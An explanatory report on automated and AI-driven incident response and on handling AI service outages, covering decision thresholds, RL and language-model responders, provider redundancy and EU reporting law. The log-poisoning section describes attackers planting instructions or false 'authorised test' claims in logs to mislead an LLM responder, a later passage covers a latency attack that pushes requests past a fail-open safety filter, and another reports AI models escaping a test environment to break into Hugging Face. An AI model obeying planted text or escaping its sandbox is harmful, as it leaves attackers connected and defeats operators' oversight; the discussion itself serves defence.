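A playbook is a written sequence of response steps for a given alarm. It might tell staff to slow an account that exceeds a token limit, notify the customer, and suspend the account if the load continues. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, 2026) notes that companies already use automated playbooks, which isolate a machine or reinstall its software when an alarm matches a known pattern.

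Engineers can read a playbook in advance and test every step. But Hammar and colleagues argue that playbooks need experts to keep them up to date and often contain instructions too vague to carry out directly. A playbook also can't cover a combination of events its writers didn't foresee.

Other systems choose each step during the incident. Some use a learned policy, a rule for picking actions that a program worked out by practicing in a simulator. Others use a language model that reads logs and alarms and writes commands. Either can respond to a situation nobody planned for, but the operator can't predict exactly what it will do.

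### A model of the decision

Researchers usually describe the problem as a partially observable Markov decision process, a model of repeated decisions made with incomplete information. Gao, Li and Hammar (2026), in *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning*, use a version with these parts:

- The hidden state, s, is the true condition of the network, including which servers an intruder controls.
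- The observations, o, are the alarms and logs that the defender can see.
- The actions, a, are the available responses, such as isolating a server or restarting a service.
- The belief, b, is the probability that the defender assigns to each possible state.
- The cost, c(s, a), is the price of taking action a when the true state is s.

The best policy has the lowest expected total cost over the whole incident. Gao and colleagues define cost as the time each action takes plus a penalty for leaving other important servers waiting. An operator with customers should also count the disruption the response causes, because isolating a healthy server cuts off its users.

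The defender updates the belief after each alarm. If b is the probability that a server is compromised, then Bayes' rule gives

new odds = old odds × P(alarm if compromised) / P(alarm if healthy),

where the odds are b / (1 − b).

### When to isolate a server

Suppose a company runs 20 model servers and checks each one every minute. A check raises an alarm 80% of the time if an intruder controls the server and 10% of the time if the server is healthy. After an alarm, an engineer needs ten minutes to get to the server and examine it.

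In the meantime, software can isolate the server, which takes it out of service for 30 minutes whether or not there is an intruder. If the software leaves an intruder connected, the intruder disables other servers, and the company loses 60 server-minutes for every minute of delay. The table compares three plans.

| Plan | Expected loss in server-minutes |
| --- | --- |
| Isolate the server now | 30 |
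| Leave it connected until the engineer arrives | 600b |
| Wait a minute, then isolate it only if the next check raises an alarm | 3 + 189b |

The last row combines two cases. If there is an intruder, the company loses 60 server-minutes while it waits. The next check then leads to isolation 80% of the time, losing another 30, and misses the intruder 20% of the time, losing another 540. The average total loss is 192. If the server is healthy, there is a 10% chance of isolating it needlessly, for an average loss of 3.

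Isolating the server is the best plan when b is above 27 / 189, or about 14%. Leaving it alone is best when b is below 3 / 411, or 0.7%. Between these values, the software should wait for the next check. With no more checks to come, it should isolate the server whenever b is above 30 / 600, or 5%, so the chance to gather more evidence raises the threshold.

Suppose one server in 1,000 is compromised to begin with. Each alarm multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.1 = 8.

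| Alarms in a row | Belief that the server is compromised | Best plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.1% | Leave it connected |
| 1 | 0.8% | Wait for the next check |
| 2 | 6.0% | Wait for the next check |
| 3 | 33.9% | Isolate it |

The thresholds change slightly as the engineer gets closer, but not enough to change these choices. The software should therefore isolate a server that is probably healthy, because losing 30 server-minutes is minor compared with the damage an intruder could do. If isolation meant losing 300 server-minutes, as it might for a load balancer, the threshold would rise to about 71%.

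The best policy has a threshold even when many more checks are possible. The expected loss of any fixed plan is a straight line when plotted against b. At each value of b, the loss from waiting is the lowest value on many such lines, so its curve can only bend downwards. Suppose isolating has no greater expected loss than waiting at some belief, and also when an intruder is certain. The waiting curve then lies on or above the isolation line everywhere in between, so isolating is at least as good as waiting there too.

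The beliefs calculated here hold only if the detector's errors are independent. If a bug repeats the same false alarm every minute, the belief should stay close to 0.8%.

### Learning to defend simulated networks

A real network has too many possible states to list a plan for each one. Gao and colleagues track seven yes-or-no facts about each server, so five servers have 2^35, or about 34 billion, possible states. To simplify the belief (the probability assigned to each state), they assume that the servers' conditions are independent of each other. This assumption is hard to justify when an intruder moves from server to server.

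Reinforcement learning does not require listing the states. A program tries actions in a simulator, receives a score and gradually shifts towards actions that led to higher scores. It may need to train on many thousands of attacks, which nobody could safely run on a live network.

The best-known simulated tests are the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions. According to *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the second challenge simulates a manufacturing plant with 12 machines, including a server the plant depends on. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) describes the two scripted attackers the defender faces. One is programmed with the fastest route to the server, and the other searches each part of the network before moving on.

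The fourth challenge uses a larger business network and a team of defending programs. The team loses points when simulated users can't work or reach a service, and when the attacker completes a damaging action, so a score closer to zero is better. Rice and colleagues tested KEEP and H-MARL Expert, the two defenders that other researchers most often use for comparison. They reproduced the published scores and then changed the attacker. The new attacker had the same techniques but gained control faster, returned to machines it already controlled and spent more of its time doing damage.

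| Defender | Average score, usual attacker | Average score, changed attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KEEP | −187 | −1,116 |
| H-MARL Expert | −136 | −843 |

Both defenders lost about six times as many points. Any defender would have lost some of those extra points, because the new attacker did more harm each time it got in. The result still shows how much a defender's score depends on one scripted opponent.

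The scores are also hard to compare. Two runs of the same policy on the same 100 simulated attacks differed by up to 14.9 points, while 4.65 points separated first and second place on the competition's leaderboard. Rice and colleagues retrained KEEP three times from different random starting points, using a partly corrected version of its training program, and the average scores ranged from −190 to −317.

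A defender can also lose points for reasons that have little to do with security. The simulator deducts one point for every order to restore a machine, even if it discards the order because the defending program is still busy. These deductions made up 41.4% of KEEP's losses. By KEEP's criterion, 45.6% of its restorations were correct. Handwritten rules got 65.2% right and recovered more machines, but scored 333 points lower because they kept sending orders to busy programs. On a live service, an unnecessary restoration could interrupt users on a healthy machine, so the share of correct restorations may matter more than the score.

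A policy can perform much worse when moved to another simulator. Saika, Du and Piplai (2026), in *Crossing the Cyber Divide*, measured this with programs that play the attacker. One program won 99.1% of its games in the simulator where it had trained but 47.4% in a similar one, even after the researchers translated the observations and actions by hand. A method for aligning the two simulators narrowed the gap, but mainly by lowering the program's win rate in the training simulator to 60.5%. Its win rate in the other simulator was 45.2%, about the same as before.

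Defenders probably face similar difficulties, since they train in the same kinds of simulators. A simulator might report that a machine is compromised, but a real defender has to infer this from incomplete logs. Real attackers also change tactics when a defence works. Rice and colleagues know of no company whose live systems use a response policy learned by reinforcement learning.

### Language models that plan a response

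A language model can read ordinary logs and propose actions that no simulator lists. Its main weakness is that it may propose plausible steps that achieve nothing. Hammar and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by fine-tuning a small open model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses. They also gave it current information about the threats named in the logs. At each step the model proposed three actions, predicted how the recovery would go after each, and chose the one that led to the shortest recovery.

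The system was tested on logs from 25 incidents and five false alarms. Recovery time was measured as the number of actions in the plan, counting actions that include unnecessary steps twice.

| Model | Average recovery time | Failed recoveries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specialised 14-billion-parameter model | 13.46 | 3.00% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.21 | 3.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.09 | 4.48% |
| OpenAI's o3 | 17.28 | 4.21% |

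The specialised model's plans were 17% shorter than those of the next best model. Its recovery time rose to 25.68 without the additional training and to 20.87 without the planning step. But the full model was no faster than o3 on logs from CIC-IDS-2017, the only one of the four datasets whose listed attacks include denial of service. Its recovery time on those logs was 12.78, compared with 12.71 for o3.

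The paper also gives the percentage of ineffective actions, which is 8.40% for the specialised model. But for every model and dataset, this figure is almost exactly five less than the recovery time, so it may be a count of wasted steps mislabelled as a percentage. If so, well over half of the average recovery time was spent on steps that made no progress.

Hammar and colleagues also derive a limit on how often the system can choose a useless action. If each proposal is useless with probability h, independently of the others, then all N proposals are useless with probability h^N. With h = 20% and three proposals, that would be 0.8%. This equals the system's error rate only if the system always recognises a useful proposal when there is one. In the experiment, errors fell much more slowly than h^N as N increased. They attribute this to the small number of simulated recoveries per action. Another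 likely reason is that one model's proposals tend to share the same mistake.

Hammar and colleagues define a useless action as one that leaves the expected recovery time unchanged. This excludes actions that make matters worse, such as wiping the wrong server, and they report no separate rate for those. They advise that, in most cases, people check the model's actions before carrying them out.

### Testing commands on a copy of the network

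More recent systems test commands on a digital twin, a working copy of the affected network, before running them on the real one. In one test by Gao and colleagues, 128 of 150 proposed actions (85%) advanced the recovery as much as a reference action did. At that rate, a recovery that needed six correct actions in a row would succeed only about 39% of the time if nothing caught the mistakes. With a digital twin to reject commands that didn't work, the system recovered a five-server network in around 90% of trials. General-purpose models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, succeeded in fewer than 75%.

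In *Hierarchical Agentic Incident Response with Digital-Twin-Validated Attack Inference*, Gao, Chen and Li (2026) extended the approach to a network of about 33 components and three attacks of increasing complexity. The system had to work out what the attacker had done as well as repair the damage. The table compares the system with the most successful of three general-purpose models in each case.

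| Attack | Specialised system: success | Best general model: success | Specialised system: planning time | Best general model: planning time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novice | 90% | 72% | 80 minutes | 29 minutes |
| Experienced | 88% | 67% | 103 minutes | 74 minutes |
| Expert | 86% | 60% | 107 minutes | 80 minutes |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the ones in this comparison, so the gap may be smaller now.

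The specialised system's commands took less than two and a half minutes to carry out, but well over an hour to plan and test. That is far too slow to stop a flooding attack, and a person may need to contain an intruder while the system is still planning. The experiments used a single GPU, and more hardware would shorten the wait.

The system correctly identified only half of the attacker's actions in the novice attack, yet its recovery rate was highest there. A trial counted as successful if the system completed all six recovery stages and its commands passed their checks in the digital twin. Either a good recovery doesn't depend on reconstructing the attack in detail, or this test was too easy. No real customers were using the network, so the trials couldn't measure how much the response would have disrupted them.

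Neither study reports a rate of harmful actions, which an operator would need before giving such a system control. If an agent saves one hour of downtime in 90% of incidents but adds ten hours in the other 10%, then over 100 incidents it saves 90 hours and adds 100, so the operator would have less downtime without it.

Two other benchmarks, Microsoft's AIOpsLab and IBM's ITBench, test how well agents diagnose and repair faulty cloud software. Many AI outages involve no attacker, so these tasks are closer to the work those outages require. The first published scores on both benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier and are for models that companies have since replaced.

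### How great is the need?

Automated attacks leave defenders less time to respond. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (13 November 2026) described ARTEX, an open-source program whose AI agents carry out most stages of a break-in. Attackers had used it since at least August. Some took under three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access, which lets an intruder control important systems. ARTEX produces conspicuous traffic that may set off alarms, but it can finish before defenders have coordinated a response. A planner that takes 107 minutes would use up more than half of those three hours even if it started as soon as the attack did.

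The FBI's description covers break-ins and stolen data, not traffic floods, but it is relevant to availability because an intruder with enough access can also shut down servers. Officials had not linked any of that month's large outages to ARTEX when Stanton (2026) reported on the warning four days later in *What is ARTEX?*

The scale of the damage is uncertain. According to the original advisory, one ARTEX attack on a backup service "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' systems, but in the copy in Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026), dated 19 November, the attack resulted only in "attempted sign-ins" to those systems.

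Reuters asked 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms about their workload in October 2026, and most reported large increases in break-ins. Many put the rise at 30 to 100%, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026). On 29 October the Israeli firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June. An operator that relies on an outside firm may therefore not get help when it needs it.

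The surge looks less severe in other firms' figures. Rapid7's incidents rose by 41% from a year earlier, but its severe incidents stayed level. Sophos and Huntress saw no increase in incidents, although Sophos's billable hours rose by 23%. The firms sell response services and the sample is small, so the survey can't give a reliable worldwide rate. It does show that several large firms ran short of staff in the same month.

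This evidence is stronger support for faster containment than for agents that choose their own steps. Software can revoke a stolen password by following a simple playbook. If most of the growth is in minor break-ins, as at Rapid7, playbooks may handle much of the increase and leave people free for unusual cases. A language model would be most useful in the longer work of finding out what happened and preparing repairs.

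### When the attacker writes the evidence

A responder has to read logs, and attackers can put text into them. A web server's log, for example, may record the page a visitor requested, the username they tried and the user-agent string that identifies their software. A person would normally ignore an instruction hidden in one of these fields, but a language model might follow it.

Attackers can also plant false evidence that contains no instructions. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (December 2026) reported that attackers' software may describe itself in words that suggest an authorised security test. (The FBI uses "super intelligence" to mean what most people call AI.) The FBI doesn't explain whether this text is meant for human analysts, automated filters or AI agents. A language model that accepted the description could mistake a break-in for routine work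 and leave the attacker connected.

False evidence can also make a responder isolate healthy servers. In the 20-server example, three alarms in a row are enough to get a server isolated, so an attacker who could trigger them on all 20 could stop the service without breaking into any of them. Bayes' rule would still give a belief of 34% for each server, because the calculation assumes that a healthy server raises an alarm only 10% of the time, which is no longer true if the attacker controls the alarms.

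Operators can reduce this risk by comparing data sources that a single attacker is unlikely to control all at once. If an application's log shows a huge load but the GPU's memory readings are normal, the log may be false. Filtering suspicious text out of the logs is less reliable, for the same reasons that apply to filtering out OverThink decoys.

The FBI recommends automatic containment, including isolating affected systems and revoking stolen credentials, with staff reviewing the actions afterwards. It also recommends that AI tools that read untrusted outside information be unable to change system settings without human validation. These recommendations are hard to combine in a language-model responder, which reads text from attackers and is meant to change settings. An operator can follow both by letting fixed rules carry out a few containment steps and requiring a person to approve anything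 the language model proposes.

### Limiting what the responder can do

An agent with administrator rights over every machine can turn one mistake into a complete outage. The FBI advises giving software short-lived credentials that allow only a specific task. Suppose a responder is allowed to isolate one of 20 equally busy servers for 30 minutes. If it chooses the wrong one and there is no spare capacity, the loss equals 1.5 minutes of total downtime. If it is allowed to isolate all 20 at once and wrongly does so, the service is down for the full 30 minutes, which is most of the downtime that a 99.9% availability target allows in a month.

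The limit has to apply to all the agent's actions together. Otherwise the agent could isolate one server at a time until none were left online. A separate program should enforce the limit, because planted text that misleads the agent could also make it ignore its own instructions.

Permissions should also depend on how easily an operator can reverse an action.

| Action | How easily staff can reverse it | Reasonable control |
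| --- | --- | --- |
| Slow one account | At once | Automatic, with an expiry time |
| Isolate one server of many | Within minutes | Automatic, up to a fixed number of servers |
| Revoke one program's credential | Quickly, though the program fails until it gets a new one | Automatic if the program isn't essential to the whole service |
| Wipe and rebuild a server | Slowly, and data without a backup is lost | Human approval, after saving a copy |
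| Shut down the whole service | Slowly, because restarting can cause a new overload | Human approval |

Approval delays the response. In the example, waiting ten minutes to isolate a compromised server would lose 600 server-minutes, while a mistaken isolation would lose only 30, so requiring approval for that step would make little sense. Wiping a server can usually wait for approval, because isolation has already stopped the intruder from using it to reach other servers. The approval request should show the evidence and the expected effect on users.

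The responder may also fail along with the service it protects. If a chatbot company runs its response agent on the same GPU servers as the chatbot, an attack that fills their memory can stop both. Using another company's model avoids that failure, but a broken network connection or an outage at the other company could still make the responder unavailable.

A small local model can serve as a backup. A model with 14 billion parameters takes up 28 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it fits on one 40-gigabyte GPU with some room for the KV cache. Running it locally also keeps sensitive logs away from an outside provider. The backup needs its own copies of recent logs and network diagrams, and a way to reach the servers when the usual login system is down. A playbook that staff can follow by hand should cover the most urgent steps in case the backup fails too.

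## What should happen when an AI service stops answering

Organisations that rely on an AI service have to decide in advance what they will do when it goes down. For example, a bank may use an AI model to check every payment for fraud. If the model stops answering, the bank can accept payments unchecked or refuse them until the model is working again.

### Failing open and failing closed

A system fails open if it carries on without a component it has lost. It fails closed if it stops until the component returns. The better choice depends on whether a missing check would do more harm than a stoppage. Suppose a check would catch a fraction p of all cases, each of these does harm H if it gets through, and stopping a legitimate case does harm S. On average, failing open does less harm if

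p × H < (1 − p) × S.

Suppose one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and refusing an honest one costs the bank $2 in lost fees and goodwill. Failing open is then better for payments below about $2,000 (999 × $2). The bank should let a $50 grocery payment through and hold a $20,000 transfer until the detector is working again.

Fraudsters who know that the detector is down will send as many payments as they can, and they may attack it themselves to create the opportunity. If that raises fraud to one payment in 50, the threshold falls to $98. The bank can limit its losses by capping what each card can spend without a check. With a cap of $100, a thief with 1,000 stolen cards could take at most $100,000.

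A triage assistant in a hospital sorts emergency patients by urgency. If the hospital fails open, doctors see patients in order of arrival, and someone having a heart attack may wait behind people with sprained ankles. If it fails closed, doctors see nobody. Both are unacceptable, so the hospital needs a substitute for the assistant, usually nurses who assess patients themselves. The software also has to make the failure obvious. If it marks patients as "not urgent" whenever the model doesn't answer, staff may not realise that nobody has assessed those patients.

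A default value like this can determine how a system fails, even if nobody chose for it to fail that way. In Cloudflare's November 2025 outage, for example, every visitor got a bot score of zero, which made some sites fail closed.

The third case is a safety filter in front of a chatbot. If the filter stops working and the chatbot fails open, the model receives requests that the filter would have stopped, although its own training may lead it to refuse some of them. If the chatbot fails closed, nobody can use it. Failing open is reasonable for a chatbot that recommends recipes. For a model that could help somebody make a biological weapon, the possible harm is so large that the operator should fail closed even if requests for such help are extremely rare. Those requests are also much more likely during an outage if an attacker caused it in order to send one.

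An attacker can exploit either choice. The *From Shield to Target* attack made a safety filter take up to 148 times as long. If the filter normally takes 50 milliseconds, that is 7.4 seconds, and a chatbot that waits two seconds would treat the filter as having failed. An attacker could get a forbidden request past a filter that fails open, or use a filter that fails closed to stop the service for all users. The operator can reduce both risks by refusing only the request that timed out. If the whole filter is down, the operator can switch users to a less capable model that would do little harm without a filter.

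### The arithmetic of a second provider

A company can keep a chatbot or an AI-based check running by paying for a second provider and switching to it when the first one fails. A provider with 99% availability is down for 432 of the 43,200 minutes in 30 days. Two such providers that fail independently are both down for

0.01 × 0.01 × 43,200 ≈ 4.3 minutes.

Real providers may share a cause of failure, such as a cloud company or a network. If each is unavailable for a fraction u of the time, and a fraction s of that downtime has a shared cause, then

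fraction of time both are down ≈ s × u + [(1 − s) × u]².

With u = 1% and s = 10%, the shared cause accounts for 43.2 minutes and coincidence for 3.5, for a total of about 47 minutes.

| Arrangement, each provider at 99% | Minutes with no provider in 30 days |
| --- | --- |
| One provider | 432 |
| Two, fully independent | 4.3 |
| Two, a tenth of downtime shared | 46.7 |
| Three, the same tenth shared by all | 43.2 |
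| Two, a twentieth of downtime shared | 25.5 |

When a tenth of the downtime is shared, a second provider still cuts the time without service by almost 90%. A third saves only another 3.5 minutes, while halving the shared downtime saves 21 minutes. A company with two providers should therefore look for what they have in common before paying for a third.

Switching also takes time. If the first provider's 432 minutes come from six outages, and the company's software needs five minutes to notice each one and switch, the company loses up to 30 minutes a month. Software that switches after a single slow answer avoids most of this delay but often switches when nothing is wrong.

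### What providers have in common

Customers often can't see which dependencies their providers share. Tauschek's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* describes a failure in June 2025 that began when Google Cloud distributed a policy with blank fields worldwide within seconds. Many Google services returned errors for about three hours. Several Cloudflare services also failed, for two hours and 28 minutes, because Cloudflare's storage service relied on outside storage that failed in the same outage. A company that bought from both Google and Cloudflare to protect itself could have lost both.

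AI providers can share a data centre as well as a cloud company or an edge network. Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would get computing capacity from SpaceX, whose AI business develops Grok. A company that uses Claude and keeps Grok as a backup may therefore depend on one supplier for part of both services. Customers have good reason to ask where each service runs, although the deal doesn't establish why the two failed on the same morning in September 2026.

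Customers can also make providers fail together by all switching at once. Suppose four providers have equal traffic and each runs at 80% of its capacity. If one fails and its users spread evenly over the others, each of those receives a third more traffic, which brings it to 107% of capacity. A company that tests its backup alone won't discover this problem, because its own traffic adds little load. As more companies arrange to switch automatically, the shared fraction s is likely to rise even if the providers have no equipment in common. A customer can pay a provider to reserve capacity, but it has to pay even in months without an outage.

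Instructions and contact lists need to be stored somewhere that won't fail with the main service. In October 2021, a maintenance command cut Meta's data centres off from one another and made Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp unreachable. Tauschek notes that Meta's internal tools failed too, which slowed the repair.

### When the second model behaves differently

Two language models can give quite different answers to the same prompt, whereas a web page looks much the same whichever company delivers it. Software often needs an answer in an exact format, and a backup model may leave out a field or call a tool with the wrong settings. It may also refuse requests that the first model accepts, or its provider may store data in a country where the customer isn't allowed to send it.

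In the example with 47 minutes of shared downtime, the company uses the backup for about 385 minutes a month. If the company's software can handle only 80% of the backup model's answers, the failures are equivalent to another 77 minutes of downtime, more than the 47 minutes when both providers are down. Tauschek advises companies to test the backup on real prompts before they need it. Continuously sending the backup a small share of ordinary traffic would also show when an update has changed its behavior.

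Agents are harder to move to a backup model than chatbots are, because they may fail halfway through a task. Suppose an agent books a flight and the model stops answering before the agent records the booking. If the backup starts the task over, it may book a second seat. The company can prevent this by saving the agent's progress after every step and giving each booking a unique number, so that the airline's system rejects a duplicate.

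A smaller model on the company's own hardware can back up either a chatbot or a response agent. It suits narrow jobs, such as sorting messages, better than open-ended ones. The hardware has to be ready before the outage, so the company pays for it all month. A GPU at $2 an hour costs $1,440 a month, or about $3.30 for each of the 432 minutes it is needed. This is cheap for a bank's payment checks but probably too expensive for a tool that helps staff write emails, since they can write their own during an hour-long outage.

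A manual procedure avoids AI failures altogether, but it is usually slower. Suppose 40 patients an hour arrive at the hospital and a nurse needs five minutes to assess one. Two nurses can assess 24 an hour, so after a two-hour outage 32 patients are still waiting. Four nurses could keep up, if the hospital can quickly call in two more. Nurses also need regular practice with the manual procedure, because people who rely on the assistant every day will get slower at working without it.

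### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. Its list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients but expressly excludes detecting financial fraud. General-purpose chatbots aren't on the list either, although a product built on one may be.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". Because redundancy is optional, a hospital's supplier doesn't have to arrange a second model if it can make the system robust in another way. The article doesn't specify what percentage of the time a system must be available.

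Article 15 also requires resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Its examples include poisoned training data and deceptive inputs, but not denial of service. A latency attack plausibly alters "performance", but a flood that fills a network link may not exploit any vulnerability in the system. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal problems with the act's robustness and cybersecurity provisions.

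None of this binds providers yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the amendment's changes, none of which alters the wording of Article 15.

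### Which outages must be reported

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to

- a person's death or serious harm to their health,
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
- a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

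The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives "temporary system downtime" as an example of an incident or malfunction, but a provider must report downtime only if it leads to one of the listed harms. If the triage assistant fails and a patient dies who would otherwise have lived, the provider has to report the outage, but it usually doesn't have to if patients only wait longer.

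The word "irreversible" excludes most disruption of infrastructure. The Commission's examples include destroyed equipment that is hard to replace and medical records that can't be reconstructed. An AI failure that stops a power company's control room for six hours might be serious, but it wouldn't meet this test if everything worked normally afterwards.

Two other European laws, NIS2 and DORA, have much shorter deadlines and cover ordinary outages better. NIS2 is a directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations, such as hospitals, energy companies and cloud providers. DORA covers banks and other financial firms, which report under it instead of NIS2. The table shows the NIS2 and DORA deadlines as the EU originally adopted them. The Article 73 deadlines come from the European Commission's *Article 73*, which includes the 2026 amendment.

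| Law | First report due | Later reports |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days after learning of the incident; 10 for a death; 2 for irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | A complete report if the first was incomplete |
| NIS2 | 24 hours after learning of the incident | A fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report a month after that |
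| DORA | 4 hours after classing the incident as major, and within 24 hours of learning of it | An update within 72 hours of the first report and a final report a month after the update |

NIS2 has applied since October 2024 and DORA since January 2025, although each country has to write NIS2 into its own law. Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes or could cause severe operational disruption, even if the disruption is reversible. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the 2026 change to the AI Act was part of a wider package the Commission published in November 2025. Another part of that package proposed a single portal for reports under several laws, including NIS2 and DORA.

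Article 73 limits duplicate reports where EU laws overlap. If a provider already has equivalent duties under another EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights, and the same limit applies to medical devices. If the triage assistant counts as a medical device, its supplier would report a death under the rules for devices.

Article 73 also requires a provider investigating a reported incident to tell the authorities before making any repair or other change to the system that could hide the cause. The draft guidance counts configuration changes and edits to log files among such changes. Engineers who need to restart a failed service quickly should save a copy of its logs and settings first.

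Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report actively exploited flaws and severe security incidents (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act*). The requirement could apply to a crash flaw in commercial model-serving software, even if no customer has suffered a long outage.

### Is a chatbot outage covered?

An ordinary outage of a general-purpose chatbot is not a reportable incident under the AI Act. Article 73 doesn't apply because the chatbot isn't a high-risk system. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, separately requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". But the definition of a serious incident still requires one of the four harms. If ChatGPT failed for a day and millions of people lost work time, that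 alone would not qualify.

It is also unclear whether some other kinds of incident must be reported. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the AI Act required OpenAI to report this, but that similar incidents in future might not have to be reported.

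NIS2 is more likely to cover a chatbot outage. It covers cloud computing services, and a company that sells access to models on shared computers arguably provides one, although NIS2 doesn't name chatbots. The EU's detailed rules treat a complete outage of a cloud service as significant if it lasts more than 30 minutes. If regulators treated AI providers as cloud providers, many of the outages described earlier would have been long enough to count as significant.

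A chatbot company's customers may also have to report an outage, even if the company doesn't. If a bank's payments stop for hours because a model provider is down, the bank has to judge whether this is a major incident that it must report under DORA. DORA also requires financial firms to plan how they would leave a supplier that supports a critical function. A bank may therefore need a tested alternative to its AI provider, even though its fraud detector isn't a high-risk system.

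In July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has also required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These include deaths and injuries caused by loss of control of a model, but not ordinary downtime.

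NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary US federal guidance. In a passage reproduced by The Art of Service, it recommends regular evaluations to show that an AI system "can fail safely". The framework leaves each organisation to decide whether that means failing open, failing closed or switching to a backup.

Most chatbot customers therefore depend on their contract. A provider that misses its promised availability may owe a credit, but the credit is usually a share of the bill. For a company that pays $1,000 a month, a 10% credit is worth $100, even if the outage cost it $20,000.

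### Should providers have to publish post-mortems?

Reports under these laws go to authorities, which don't normally publish them. A public post-mortem explains what failed, why, and what the company has changed. OpenAI and Cloudflare have voluntarily published detailed ones, but DeepSeek gave no cause for its seven-hour outage in March 2026. After the overlapping failures that September, analysts interviewed for ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call* called for more openness from AI companies.

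The best argument for making post-mortems compulsory is that customers can't estimate shared downtime without them. In the earlier example, both providers were down at once for 4 minutes if their failures were independent, and for 47 minutes if they shared a tenth of their downtime. A customer who knows only that both failed on the same morning can't tell which figure applies. Post-mortems also let other operators check their own systems for the same fault. The company that publishes gets little of this benefit and bears the embarrassment, so companies will probably publish too few post-mortems if publication is voluntary. Voluntary publication also makes open companies look less reliable than secretive ones.

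Arnold and Llerena (2026) make a related argument in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, which is that the break-in at Hugging Face shows a need for stronger information-sharing requirements. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its own models were responsible. Their concern is security breaches, where other possible victims may need a warning within hours. Waiting a few weeks for an explanation does less harm after an outage caused by a configuration error.

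A published post-mortem can help attackers. If a company reveals that its login database failed at 50,000 requests a second, an attacker knows what to target and how much traffic to send. This is a good reason to delay publication until the company has fixed the weakness and to leave out exact limits. Outsiders usually can't trigger configuration errors, so the risk of helping attackers is a weak reason to keep those errors secret permanently.

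Legal liability is harder to deal with, because a company that expects customers to quote its post-mortem in court will let lawyers write it, and the result may satisfy the law without explaining the failure. The Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal, but this doesn't stop customers from using the facts in a published report. Lawmakers could bar courts from treating a post-mortem as evidence of fault, but that would make it harder for injured customers to prove their claims.

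Too many reports would also be a problem. In its draft guidance, the Commission defends limiting reports to serious incidents by arguing that authorities would otherwise receive information that requires no action. A rule for post-mortems would need a similar threshold, but the length of an outage alone would be a poor measure. Ten minutes without service for six million active users and ten hours for 100,000 both add up to a million user-hours. A threshold in user-hours would treat these outages alike, but companies would have to count affected users honestly, and they would have a reason to undercount.

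A reasonable rule would require a confidential report within days and a public explanation of large outages within a month or two, once engineers have fixed the fault. Early accounts often need correcting, as Microsoft's did after its November 2026 outage. The public explanation should name any outside supplier whose failure contributed, because customers need that information to choose a backup that won't fail at the same time.
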